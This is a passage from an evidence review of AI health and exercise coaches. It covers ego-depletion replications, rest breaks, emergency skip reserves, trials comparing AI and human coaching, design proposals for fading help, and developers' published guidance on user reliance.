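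### Is willpower a limited supply?

A better-known theory holds that every act of self-control draws on a single limited resource. Psychologists call the result *ego depletion*. If the theory is right, turning down a biscuit at lunch leaves the woman less able to make herself run at seven, and a coach could help by making almost any decision for her. The effort-recovery model doesn't imply this, because it concerns the particular abilities a person has strained. Nor does the idea that effort becomes harder to justify as people tire, since a large enough reward could still get a tired person to run.

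To test the theory, researchers give half the participants a first task that takes self-control and the other half an easier version, then compare the two groups on a second task. A 2010 meta-analysis put the effect at 0.62 standard deviations, but replications run jointly by many laboratories have found much smaller effects. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports 0.04, from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. Dang, Barker and Baumert (2021), in *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, found 0.10 with 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, or 0.16 after leaving out people who may have answered at random.

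In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, the largest of these tests, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06, which could easily be chance. The results were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was a modest one of around 0.30, the size they used for comparison. They excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at 0.08.

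Twenty of the laboratories measured persistence directly. Participants crossed out letters on a page, following a simple or a complicated rule, and then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen. Two of the three figures were impossible to trace this way, and people could ring a bell to stop. Those who had followed the complicated rule gave up slightly sooner, by 0.15 standard deviations, though they didn't make clearly fewer attempts. Across all 36 laboratories, people who had done the harder first task felt more tired (3.29 against 2.89 on a seven-point scale) but no less motivated.

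Supporters of the theory think these tasks were too short. In the review *Self-control and limited willpower*, supporters describe the effect as well established and recommend longer and stronger first tasks. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, also proposed that the strength of the first task might matter, and used one that lasted 30 to 40 minutes. One of the theory's defenders, writing in Unsafe Science's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, calls depletion "a kind of fatigue". In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht, who worked on the 36-laboratory test, says he thinks the trouble began when some of the theory's originators insisted that depletion was something other than fatigue.

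So both sides accept that long, hard work tires people. But if it takes half an hour of demanding work to produce a reliable effect, five minutes of choosing a workout won't reduce the woman's willpower much. The weakness of the effect may also help explain why the partner-help experiments gave opposite results for mentally tired women.

### What a short break does

Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *Give me a break!*, pooled 22 samples, with 2,335 people in total, to measure how breaks of up to ten minutes affect students and employees. Breaks made people feel more energetic by 0.36 standard deviations and less tired by 0.35. The average person who took a break felt more energetic than about 64% of those in the comparison groups, some of whom had also had a pause of some kind.

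Breaks improved performance by only 0.16 standard deviations overall, which could be due to chance. The gain depended on the work that came before the break. Breaks clearly helped with creative tasks (0.38) and clerical ones (0.56, from just two studies), but not with demanding mental tasks (−0.09). Performance was better after longer breaks, by about 0.07 standard deviations for each extra minute. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people need more than ten minutes to recover from very draining work.

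The reviewers rated only four of the 22 studies as having a low risk of bias. They also left out two extreme results, including a reported reduction in fatigue of more than 13 standard deviations. The studies measured energy, fatigue and performance soon after the break, so they can't show whether people who take breaks stick with a goal for longer.

### Days off that are part of the plan

Skipping a day gives the woman a longer rest, but an unplanned skip can make her feel that she has failed. *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves* (Sharif and Shu, 2021) reviews research on how people respond to such failures. In one study, people who missed a deadline handed in their work later than people who had set no goal. In another, dieters ate more ice cream after a snack they believed was fattening than after one they believed was light, although both had the same calories.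 Psychologists call this response to a lapse the "what-the-hell" effect. So a person can give up a goal after one missed day, even though the day hardly weakened the habit.

Sharif and Shu tested a remedy they call an *emergency reserve*, a small allowance of skips that people can use if they need to. Students and staff at an American university tracked their steps for a normal week, and the researchers set each person a daily target 20% above their average. They randomly assigned 273 people to one of four goals for the next four weeks. Nobody earned money for reaching a target.

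| Weekly goal | Days a week on target | On target the day after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 2.83 | 37% |
| Five days | 3.11 | 44% |
| Seven days, with two emergency skips a week | 4.00 | 55% |
| Seven days, with eight emergency skips to use over the four weeks | 3.82 | 48% |

A goal of five days a week and a goal of seven with two skips require the same amount of walking, but people with the skips reached their target on almost one more day a week. The figures for the day after a miss are weaker evidence, because people who reach their target more often will also reach it more often after a miss, whatever the reason. Twenty-eight people also quit or were dropped for not recording their steps.

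The skips don't seem to have worked by giving people rest, because people who had them took fewer days off. *Designing More Effective Goals by Using Emergency Reserves* (Sharif and Shu, 2016), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives the number of weeks in which people reached their target on all seven days. Over four weeks, people with skips averaged 0.40 or 0.49 such weeks, compared with 0.10 for people with the five-day goal.

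An online experiment with 1,206 people supports the same conclusion. Some had a goal of solving all five word puzzles, and the researchers made half of them fail the second. Those who failed tried 1.50 more puzzles on average, compared with 2.03 for those who succeeded. Other people had the same goal but also had one "emergency" point to replace a failed puzzle, and they tried about two more puzzles whether they had failed or not. The point gave nobody a rest, so Sharif and Shu's explanation seems better. They think such a reserve keeps people committed by letting them feel they are still making progress.

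In the walking experiment, people who missed their target after using up their skips met it the next day 45% of the time, and those who had a skip but chose not to use it did so 39% of the time. Both rates were about the same as for people who had never had skips. This is a small sign that running out of skips does no harm, though people decided when to use them. The flexible four-week allowance worked better than the plain seven-day goal only for people who scored higher on self-control, whereas the weekly allowance helped people at every level. Sharif told Knowledge at Wharton that the next step was to find the best size for a reserve.

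### Where the time saved by AI goes

An hour saved by an assistant works as rest only if the woman spends some of it resting. Most of the evidence on how people use saved time comes from paid work, where an employer may expect them to fill it with more work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. Among those who used chatbots, 85% said they spent the saved time on other job tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

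Suh and Oh (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, based on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. People who had used AI in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Those who saved more time didn't produce more, so Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the savings as leisure on the job. But the share of time users spent on leisure at work rose by only 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour a week, which is roughly a third of the time saved. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even if their output hadn't changed.

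The Danish survey asked people what they did with the time they saved, and they may not think of a slower afternoon as a break. The Korean survey inferred how people used the time from their hours and output. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 6,000 workers, in which those who used an AI tool spent three fewer hours a week on email and no less time in meetings. This is better evidence that AI saves time than people's estimates of their own hours, but it doesn't show whether anyone rested.

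Some people end up with less rest when they use AI. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California, Berkeley, in which employees took on a wider range of tasks and filled their natural breaks with more prompting. The researchers followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months (Hamilton, *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*). Fortune also describes a Boston Consulting Group study which found that closely overseeing AI tools made mental fatigue worse. The woman could have the same trouble if she has to check every meal her coach logs from a photo.

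*AI and the Extended Workday* uses time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and links greater exposure to AI in an occupation with longer hours and less leisure. Exposure measures how much AI could affect a job, not whether a given person used it. By contrast, a second Fortune article (2026) reports research by Zoom in which workers quietly kept the saved time for themselves, and some used it for gym classes. Zoom sells AI tools, so it has an interest in that result.

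At home, people can decide for themselves how to use the time they save. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which households that started using ChatGPT spent more time online, most of it on leisure. Whether that leisure helps someone recover depends on the person. Under the effort-recovery model, an evening of browsing should be more restful for a builder than for someone who has looked at a screen all day.

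No study has tested whether AI help with a personal goal leaves people more rested, or whether that rest helps them persist longer. The closest evidence is from the chatbot experiments by Liu and colleagues. People with the chatbot tended to skip more problems than the control group after losing access to it, even though they had done less work and should have been fresher. But the sessions were too short to tire anyone much, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit at the end of a working day.

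### A pause or a replacement

A person who takes a break still has to do the work afterward. A runner who takes Thursday off still has to plan next week's training and run on Sunday, and she is nearly as skilled at both as she was on Wednesday. If an AI coach plans every week for her, planning never tires her, but she doesn't get better at it. The difference between taking a break and using the coach shrinks when the break lasts a week or more, because she is then less likely to come back.

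Who decides on the pause may also matter. *Unable to Switch Off* lists four experiences that help people recover from work: switching off mentally, relaxing, mastering something and having control over one's time. A day off that the woman chooses gives her some control. If the coach cancels the run because her watch recorded a bad night's sleep, she gets the same hours of rest but hasn't chosen them.

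Running can help someone with a desk job recover from work. It uses abilities that the job didn't strain, takes her mind off work and gives her something to get better at. Albulescu and colleagues cite studies in which stretching and exercise during breaks were linked to better mood and less fatigue. A coach that shortens her run because she has had a hard day may be cutting the most restful part of that day.

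## What trials of AI health coaches have found

Studies of fraction problems and gym payments give only indirect evidence of how an AI coach affects exercise over several months. A few trials have tested coaching software directly, on people trying to move more or lose weight. The most informative one lasted a year and compared an AI coach with human coaches.

### A year with an app or a human coach

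The Diabetes Prevention Program is an American diet and exercise course for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the level for diabetes. Adults who complete a human-led course are 58% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). But *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which only about 35% of people referred to a course took part, partly because of travel and clashing schedules.

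Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, tested whether software could do the coaching. They randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to one of two kinds of programme. In one, trained coaches met groups by video, weekly for the first 16 sessions and then every two to four weeks. In the other, people got a phone app called Sweetch and a digital scale that sends it readings.

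Sweetch picks its messages using data such as a person's location, calendar, steps and weight. If the calendar is full, for example, it sends a message suited to someone short of time. It then records whether the person acted and adjusts later messages accordingly, a method called reinforcement learning. Mathioudakis (2026) notes in *AI for Diabetes Prevention* that Sweetch didn't use a language model, so people couldn't talk things over with it as the woman can with her coach.

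The table combines the trial's main results with figures from two other sources. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) reviews such programmes, and EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports how participants felt about them.

| | AI coach | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
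| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the benchmark for reducing diabetes risk | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Typical weekly exercise | 211 minutes | 174 minutes |
| Would have preferred the other kind of coach | 46.5% | 31.5% |

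HbA1c measures average blood sugar over the past few months. To meet the benchmark, people had to achieve at least one of the three results listed below it and keep their HbA1c out of the diabetic range all year.

The trial tested for *non-inferiority*, which means showing that a new treatment is not worse than the established one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 15 percentage points. An ordinary trial may find no clear difference because it had too few people, but a non-inferiority trial has to rule out a difference larger than the margin. The AI group's success rate was 0.2 points lower than the human group's, and the statistical range around that figure went down to 8.2 points lower. That is within the 15-point margin, so the AI programme passed.

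The AI could still be less effective than human coaches. If human coaches get 32% of people to the benchmark, the AI's true rate could be about 24%. The margin was also generous, because an AI programme with a rate of only 17% would have been right at its limit.

We also can't conclude from this result that either kind of coaching worked, because everyone in the trial was offered a coach. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a six-month trial of *Alive-PD*, an automated programme that set weekly goals by email, web and phone. HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 points among people who had the programme and 0.18 points among people who had only their usual medical care. Automated coaching did better, but the uncoached group's average fall nearly met the 0.2-point benchmark, so some of the people who succeeded with Sweetch or a human coach would probably have succeeded without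 coaching.

### What starting and finishing show about burden

Participants were randomly assigned to the programmes, so the two groups should have been about equally keen. If more people start one programme, the most likely reason is that it is easier to start. People with the app could begin whenever they liked, whereas people with a human coach had to wait for a course and be free when it met. EMJ reports that the typical wait was 11 days for the app and 26 for the human-led course. This is similar to the college-aid form, where a single obstacle kept people from something they wanted.

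The trial probably made the human courses easier to join than they normally are. The researchers paid the fees and enrolled people only when a course was due to begin within 30 days. The courses met by video because of the pandemic, so nobody had to travel. Even so, 17% of the people referred to a human coach never started, compared with 7% of those referred to the app.

The completion rates are harder to interpret. Among people who started, 68% of the AI group and 61% of the human group completed their programme. If the two groups had started at the same rate, the gap in completion would have been about half as large and could have been due to chance.

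Completion was also defined differently in the two groups. People with a human coach had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months and stay for at least nine months. People with the app had to use it in at least eight different weeks of the first six months and still be using it nine months after installing it. Opening an app a few times in a week takes less effort than attending a group session, so the higher completion rate is reasonable evidence that the AI programme was less of a burden, but not that it made people more determined.

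People stayed in the AI programme although they liked it less than the human-led one, which scored higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction. Woolley and colleagues found that people stuck to their resolutions better when they enjoyed them, so we might have expected more people to drop the app. Perhaps it was easy enough to fit into a day to make up for being less enjoyable. People also have little reason to formally quit a programme that only requires them to glance at a phone.

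### Using the app and doing the exercise

The AI group had a higher completion rate, but equal shares of the AI and human groups met the target that combined exercise with weight loss. According to wrist monitors, the typical person in the AI group exercised 36 minutes a week more than the typical person in the human group, though individuals varied so much that the two groups largely overlapped.

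There is also little sign that the app made people more active than before. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, reports that 151 members of the AI group typically exercised for 250 minutes a week before they received the app, compared with 211 minutes during the trial. The figures cover slightly different sets of people, and the trial figure averages 11 separate weeks of monitoring, so we shouldn't conclude that activity fell. But volunteers who already exercised this much were a poor group for testing whether a coach can get inactive people moving.

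Lalani and colleagues also found that the typical person opened the app on 98 of 330 days, and that use declined gradually over the year. The third of people who used it most, on more than 175 days, had about 3.3 times the odds of losing 5% of their weight as the third who used it least, on fewer than 50 days, but they were no more likely to meet the exercise target. The frequent users may have been more motivated to begin with. Losing weight could also have led people to use the app more, since it is pleasant to see progress.

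Lalani and colleagues suggest that use may have declined partly because some people had learned what they needed early on. The lack of a link between app use and exercise would fit this explanation, but it would fit equally well if the app had never affected exercise.

The results for people who didn't complete their programme are also hard to interpret. Halsey (2025), in *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial*, reports that 74% of the successful people in the AI group had completed the programme, compared with 56% in the human group. From those shares we can work out success rates for each kind of participant:

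| | Met the benchmark after completing | Met the benchmark without completing |
|---|---|---|
| AI coach | about 37% | about 23% |
| Human coaches | about 35% | about 28% |

Mathioudakis and colleagues suggest that continued use may matter more with an app, because people have to keep themselves going, while a few structured sessions with a coach may be enough. If so, human coaching would have more lasting effects. But the gap in the human group is small, and motivated people are more likely both to finish a programme and to lose weight. Some people who succeeded without finishing may also have seen their blood sugar drop anyway.

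The app's users were most positive about the monitoring. Half agreed that the digital scale had helped them towards their goals, and nearly as many said the same of the weight and activity tracking. Only 29% said so of the personalised notifications, which are the AI's main contribution. This monitoring takes over record-keeping but leaves the person to do the exercise, so on the conditional view it is the sort of chore that is fine to hand over. The software chose when to send the notifications and kept adjusting the times, which would also make them a poor cue for a habit.

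The trial supports the view that a low-burden programme keeps more people involved while they have it. It can't show what happened afterwards, because the last measurements came at 12 months and the protocol included no follow-up.

### Does a coach that talks get people to do more?

Language models can do things Sweetch couldn't, such as discuss why someone missed a run. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested what this adds, using an iPhone app they built with weekly plans, activity tracking, reminders and a garden on the lock screen that grew as the user made progress. They randomly assigned 54 people with low or moderate activity to use the app for four weeks with or without a language-model coach called Beebo. People without Beebo typed answers to the same questions about their goals into a form and made their plans from a menu.

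Both groups became much more active. On average, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, as measured by their own wearable devices. The share who did at least 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 31% to 74% with Beebo and from 41% to 71% without it.

The groups did not clearly differ in how much they exercised. Daily steps initially rose by about 690 less with Beebo than without it, but the difference then shifted in Beebo's favor by about 230 steps a day each week. Both results could be due to chance, and Jörke and colleagues say they would have needed hundreds of people to detect effects of the size common for health apps. If the weekly trend were real, it would have closed the initial gap in about three weeks, around when the study ended.

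The rise in both groups can't be credited entirely to the app, because the study had no group without it. Participants had signed up because they were ready to be more active, and they were paid between $126 and $250. The study also ran in May and June, so the three months before it included some colder weather.

The two groups did differ in how they thought about exercise. On five-point scales, the belief that one's current activity is good for one's health rose by 1.2 points with Beebo and 0.8 without it. Satisfaction with one's activity level rose by 1.4 points with Beebo and 1.0 without it. In interviews, people with Beebo described enjoying exercise more, counting gardening as activity, and forgiving themselves for missed sessions. But the survey measure of enjoyment rose by almost the same amount in both groups (0.3 points with Beebo and 0.2 without it). The researchers didn't test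 any of the survey differences for statistical significance, because they had asked so many questions that some differences would have appeared by chance.

Beebo's users also rated exercise about 0.6 points easier after the four weeks, compared with 0.1 for the others. This lowers the effort term in the decision rule, which should make people exercise more. However, neither group's confidence in being able to exercise regularly changed, so the other terms may not have changed much. Exercise may also have felt easier partly because Beebo made it less demanding. Several users liked being able to move or shorten a session they would otherwise have missed, but one said the AI was "talking me out of doing the work", and another complained that it never pushed them to do more.

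People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app but were not measurably more active. Their engagement also faded quickly, from about seven minutes on the first day to under two and a half on the last. When asked what kept them on track, people in both groups mostly mentioned the plans, the garden and the notifications rather than the chat. Similarly, in the career-coach trial, written questions did about as well as a conversation with an AI.

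Jörke and colleagues argue that the change in beliefs could lead to more activity later. That is plausible, since people who see exercise as worthwhile have more reason to continue, but the study ended too early to test it. The group without Beebo also received help, though of a different kind, so the study shows only how people persist with help.

### Sympathy and a fitter self

Coaching chatbots usually try to sound caring. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. They built three versions of a WhatsApp coach using the same language model. One avoided empathetic replies, one replied in the model's usual way, and one followed a framework based on how health professionals answer patients. Participants switched versions every week for six weeks and talked to the chatbot every two days.

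Whichever version people used, their self-reported daily steps rose by an average of 69 with each day in the study, which would add up to about 2,900 extra steps a day after six weeks. People's intention to follow the advice and their confidence in their ability to do so improved faster with the most empathetic version than with the least empathetic one, by about half a point on a five-point scale over six weeks. But steps did not clearly differ between the two, and people often rated the unempathetic version as more engaging. As in Bloom, the chatbot's manner seems to have affected what people said about exercise more than how much they did.

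The figures for steps come from only 13 people. Of the 33 who began, 16 dropped out before they had tried all three versions, and the researchers excluded four more because of missing surveys or a faulty setup. Those who remained were probably the ones doing well. Dropout was lowest among people who started with the most empathetic version. This could mean that early sympathy keeps people going, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be luck.

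Only two of the 56 people who enrolled in the Bloom trial dropped out. Participants earned more than those in the WhatsApp group, and researchers interviewed them at the start, phoned them after a week and checked whether they were completing their surveys. People who download a coaching app on their own get neither the payment nor this support, so their persistence may be closer to that of the WhatsApp group.

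He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, tried to motivate people by showing them a fitter version of themselves. They filmed models exercising with good form and used AI to put each participant's face on a model with the body type the participant wanted. In a one-week experiment with 28 people, those who saw these videos improved their exercise performance, but encouragement from an AI copy of the participant's own voice had no significant effect.

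The researchers then compared the videos with no videos for four weeks, with 31 people. The video group performed better throughout, but their improvement slowed after two weeks. This doesn't necessarily mean that the videos were wearing off, since people usually gain fitness fastest at the start. In interviews, people described getting used to the videos while adopting the fitter self as their own goal. If the goal has really become their own, they should keep exercising without the videos. The study didn't test this, because the video group had the videos for all four weeks. It also measured performance, not persistence.

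### Longer programmes and what comes after

Most coaching studies are too short, or lose too many people, to measure persistence over a year. In a ten-month study of an activity tracker, cited by He and colleagues, only 38% of people continued after the first week. A search by Ekwunife and colleagues found 11 studies of AI programmes for people at risk of diabetes. Only one, by Mathioudakis and colleagues, was a randomised trial. Ten of the 11 tested commercially developed products.

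Dropout can make a programme look far more successful than it was. One study in the review followed 3,933 users of Lark, a commercial coaching app. The 414 people who recorded their weight after 12 months, about one in ten, had lost an average of 4.1%. If everyone else had lost nothing, the average loss across all users would have been about 0.4%. The true average is probably between these figures, because people can lose weight without recording it.

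The largest comparison in the review found that AI made no difference. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) sent 1,048 adults in rural India two WhatsApp messages a week for six months, either standard or personalised by AI. Both groups had the same change in body mass index and the same odds of exercising for half an hour a day. People weren't randomly assigned, so existing differences between the groups could have hidden an effect. Two messages a week also save people very little work, so the result is stronger evidence against personalised wording than against a coach that plans someone's week.

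Automated coaching can still increase activity, at least in the short term. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which older chatbots, mostly built on fixed scripts, raised activity by an average of 735 steps a day. The language models in Bloom and the WhatsApp study were meant to improve on this, but neither study had a group without an app, so it is unclear whether they did.

None of these coaching trials included a withdrawal test. The studies reviewed by Ekwunife and colleagues lasted between 33 days and 12 months, and their results come from the programmes, not from a later period without them. The diabetes trial compared AI coaching with human coaching, so even a later check on both groups would have shown only which kind left people better off, not whether either left them worse off than no coaching.

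A trial of diet advice came closest to showing a lasting result. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes an experiment by Ben-Yacov and colleagues with 225 adults who had prediabetes. For six months, some followed a diet that software had tailored to their blood-sugar responses, with an app linked to a glucose monitor, and the others followed a Mediterranean diet. Daily time with high blood sugar fell by 1.3 hours on the tailored diet and 0.3 hours on the Mediterranean diet, and the tailored diet still had an advantage at 12 months.

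If people spent the second six months without the software, this would be encouraging evidence that they can persist unaided. Even then, better blood sugar could mean that they had kept eating carefully, or that they had learned which foods suited them and no longer needed to try as hard.

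## How AI coaches could be designed and tested for lasting persistence

The trials of AI coaches didn't test what people do after losing one, but a company building a coach still has to decide who writes the goal, who plans the week and what happens in month four. It can draw on other experiments, though some are more relevant than others. In the table, a choice is *tested* if an experiment varied that feature and measured what people did, *inferred* if the evidence comes from a different task or from something other than behaviour, and *untested* if there is little more than an argument for it.

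| Design choice | Support while people have the help | Support after the help ends |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person write the goal | Tested over 16 weeks, with walking targets | Tested for two weeks with written goals and eight weeks with walking targets |
| Take over logging and logistics before deciding and doing | Inferred | Inferred |
| Tie the action to a daily event instead of a notification | Tested over four weeks, with mixed results | Inferred |
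| Fade the help | Untested | Untested |
| Allow planned slack | Tested over four weeks | Untested |
| Ask whether the person wants independence or lasting support | Untested | Untested |

### The objections to each choice

People act more on goals they wrote or chose themselves, so a coach should ask questions and leave the wording to the user. The main objection is that some people will then have no goal, and no experiment has compared having an AI-written goal with having none. As a compromise, a coach could get the person talking, offer a rough draft and ask her to rewrite it. This may preserve her sense of ownership, since Chi and colleagues cite research in which people felt more ownership of AI-assisted writing when they had given the AI longer and more detailed prompts.

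Logging and logistics are the safest tasks for an AI coach to take over, because people learn little from doing them. But if a coach offers to make the decisions too, many people will probably let it. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the chatbot would give a complete answer on request, 61% of the people who had it used it mainly to get answers, and 27% used it for hints or clarification.

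But people can have good reasons to delegate. A nurse who has made decisions all night may want a coach so that she doesn't have to make another, and she may not want to become good at planning exercise. Withholding help can also drive people away. In the career-coach trial, most of those who abandoned the first session were in the group that had to answer written questions for 20 minutes.

Event-based cues such as finishing breakfast made behaviour more automatic than reminders did, but people with reminders repeated the behaviour more often. A coach that drops notifications on the first day may therefore lead to fewer walks. Shift workers may also have no daily event to use as a cue. One compromise is to send people their own plans the evening before, so that breakfast still comes right before the walk. Chi and colleagues cite a study in which reminders recorded in people's own voices helped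 them complete daily tasks.

Fading has the weakest support of the six relative to how often people recommend it. Fading on a fixed schedule ignores whether the user is ready. Fading based on performance takes readiness into account, but it reduces help as the user improves, which gives a user who likes the help a small reason to do badly.

Fading out support can also harm people with a chronic illness or disability when the help makes up for a difficulty that practice won't remove. Someone with arthritis may have two good weeks, lose her support because the software rated her as ready, and then have a flare-up with no help adjusting her plan. A wheelchair user whose coach finds step-free routes gains nothing from having to find them herself.

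In a four-week experiment, a small reserve of allowed skips helped people reach a walking target more often. Participants didn't treat the skips as days off, but users might after six months. A day missed because of illness shouldn't count as a skip, because the person could then run out of skips through no fault of their own.

An AI coach can easily ask users whether they want independence or lasting support. However, users may not know in their first week, and a company that earns more from lasting support can word the question to encourage that answer. So the coach would have to ask again later, in neutral words, and adjust its help if the answer changes.

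### Twelve weeks with one walker

A hypothetical user is a retired bus driver of 66 who has hardly walked since the autumn. His doctor says walking is safe. He tells the coach that he would like to manage without it eventually, because he doesn't want to pay for an app for ever. When the coach asks what he misses, he mentions his allotment, two kilometres away. The coach asks him for a date but leaves the wording of the goal to him, and he types, "Walk to the allotment and back by the end of June." He will start by walking ten minutes a day, straight after washing up from breakfast, and can skip two days a week.

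| Weeks | What the coach does | What he does | What the coach has stopped doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Logs walks from his phone, picks each day's route, sends his plan back to him every evening | Walks, and decides when to use a skip | Nothing yet |
| 5–8 | Logs walks, offers two routes, sends his plan only after a missed day | Chooses the route and plans three days of each week | Sending daily messages, choosing for him |
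| 9–10 | Logs walks, comments on his plan if he asks | Plans the whole week | Sending messages, suggesting routes |
| 11 | Nothing, though his phone still counts his steps with his permission | Everything | Everything |
| 12 | Shows him week 11 beside the two weeks before it and asks what he wants next | Decides whether to cancel, carry on or go back a stage | |

The timing is loosely based on research on habits. If he walks on 80% of days, he will have done about 22 walks after four weeks. If each walk counts as one day on the median curve from Lally and colleagues, that gives an automaticity score of about 23 out of 42. After twelve weeks, he will have done about 67 walks and will score about 33. But exercise seemed to become automatic more slowly than eating or drinking in that study, so week 11 may be too early for him to do without the coach. He therefore treats that week as a trial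 without it, and decides whether to cancel only after seeing how it went.

The coach also needs rules for when to go back a stage. Suppose it does so whenever he walks on three days or fewer in a week. If he is still walking on 80% of days, he will have a week that bad by chance only about once in 30 weeks. If he has slumped to 50% of days, half of his weeks will be that bad, so the coach will detect the slump after two weeks on average. Waiting for two bad weeks in a row would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would take about six weeks to detect the same slump. The quicker rule is better here because losing the habit during a slow response would be worse than getting a week of help he didn't need.

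The coach should respond differently to pain or illness. If he reports that his hip hurts, the coach stops fading its help, doesn't count the missed days, and suggests that he see his doctor before it offers a shorter walk. The phone can't tell whether he stopped because of a sore hip or because he lost interest, so the coach has to ask him. If he asks for a full plan in week 9, the coach gives him one straight away and asks only whether he wants to go back to planning next Sunday. He is an adult who wants to get to his allotment, and refusing him a plan could make him quit.

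If he had said at the start that he wanted lasting support, the coach would have kept the arrangement from weeks 5 to 8 and asked again in week 12. That arrangement would also suit someone whose condition flares up, with the coach doing more of the planning in bad weeks. The thresholds in this example are guesses that a trial could improve.

### What developers want their models to do about reliance

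Coaching companies often build on another company's language model, so their coaches start with the behaviour its developer trained into it. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in its public Model Spec, and published a new version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that its models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

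The most relevant guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec concerns users who want to learn the thing they are asking the model to do. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese report comparing the new text with the previous one, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together, without giving an unwanted lecture. This is close to what the walker's coach does in week 9, and it puts people's right to delegate above any theory about which effort is good for them.

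In another example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order without comment or to refuse. The model should ask whether the user intends an exception or would like to wait before deciding. A coach could treat a cancelled walk the same way. But the example doesn't cover the harder case of a user who calls it an exception every night for a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The passages he quotes do suggest an answer for the repeated exceptions. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations that would help the user reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what someone will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". So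 the coach could mention the month of exceptions and then let the user decide.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users and developers can change most of OpenAI's rules, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. The previous year's rulebook (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints and never the solution. If a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints. A company could use the same ranking of developer instructions over user requests to build a coach that makes people plan for themselves, or one that does all the work for them.

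Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who has said that they want to improve. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. For a coach, this difference probably matters less than whether the model still remembers the user's original goal in week 9.

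Models can also fall short of their developers' published aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with an earlier version of the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover all kinds of behaviour, so they don't measure how often a model offers to work with someone who wants to learn. Developers have paid more attention to emotional reliance, which Search Engine Journal describes as an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. That description wouldn't cover a walker who merely lets an app choose his route.

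Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how often AI undermined people's own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions, and concluded that the potential for this appears to be increasing. An AI coach that writes someone's training plan needn't undermine their judgment, but one that tells them what they ought to want could.

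The health coaches' own documentation focuses more on what the product will do for people. The features in Google's instructions for Health Coach take work away from the user, and none gives it back. Jörke and colleagues report other problems in an interview study of WHOOP Coach, an AI coach for people who wear the company's fitness tracker. Users found some responses generic and impersonal, thought the coach focused too much on performance, and had to give it a lot of context before it could tell them anything useful. A coach that has only someone's heart rate data can't judge whether that person is ready to plan alone.

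### Who gains when people keep using the coach

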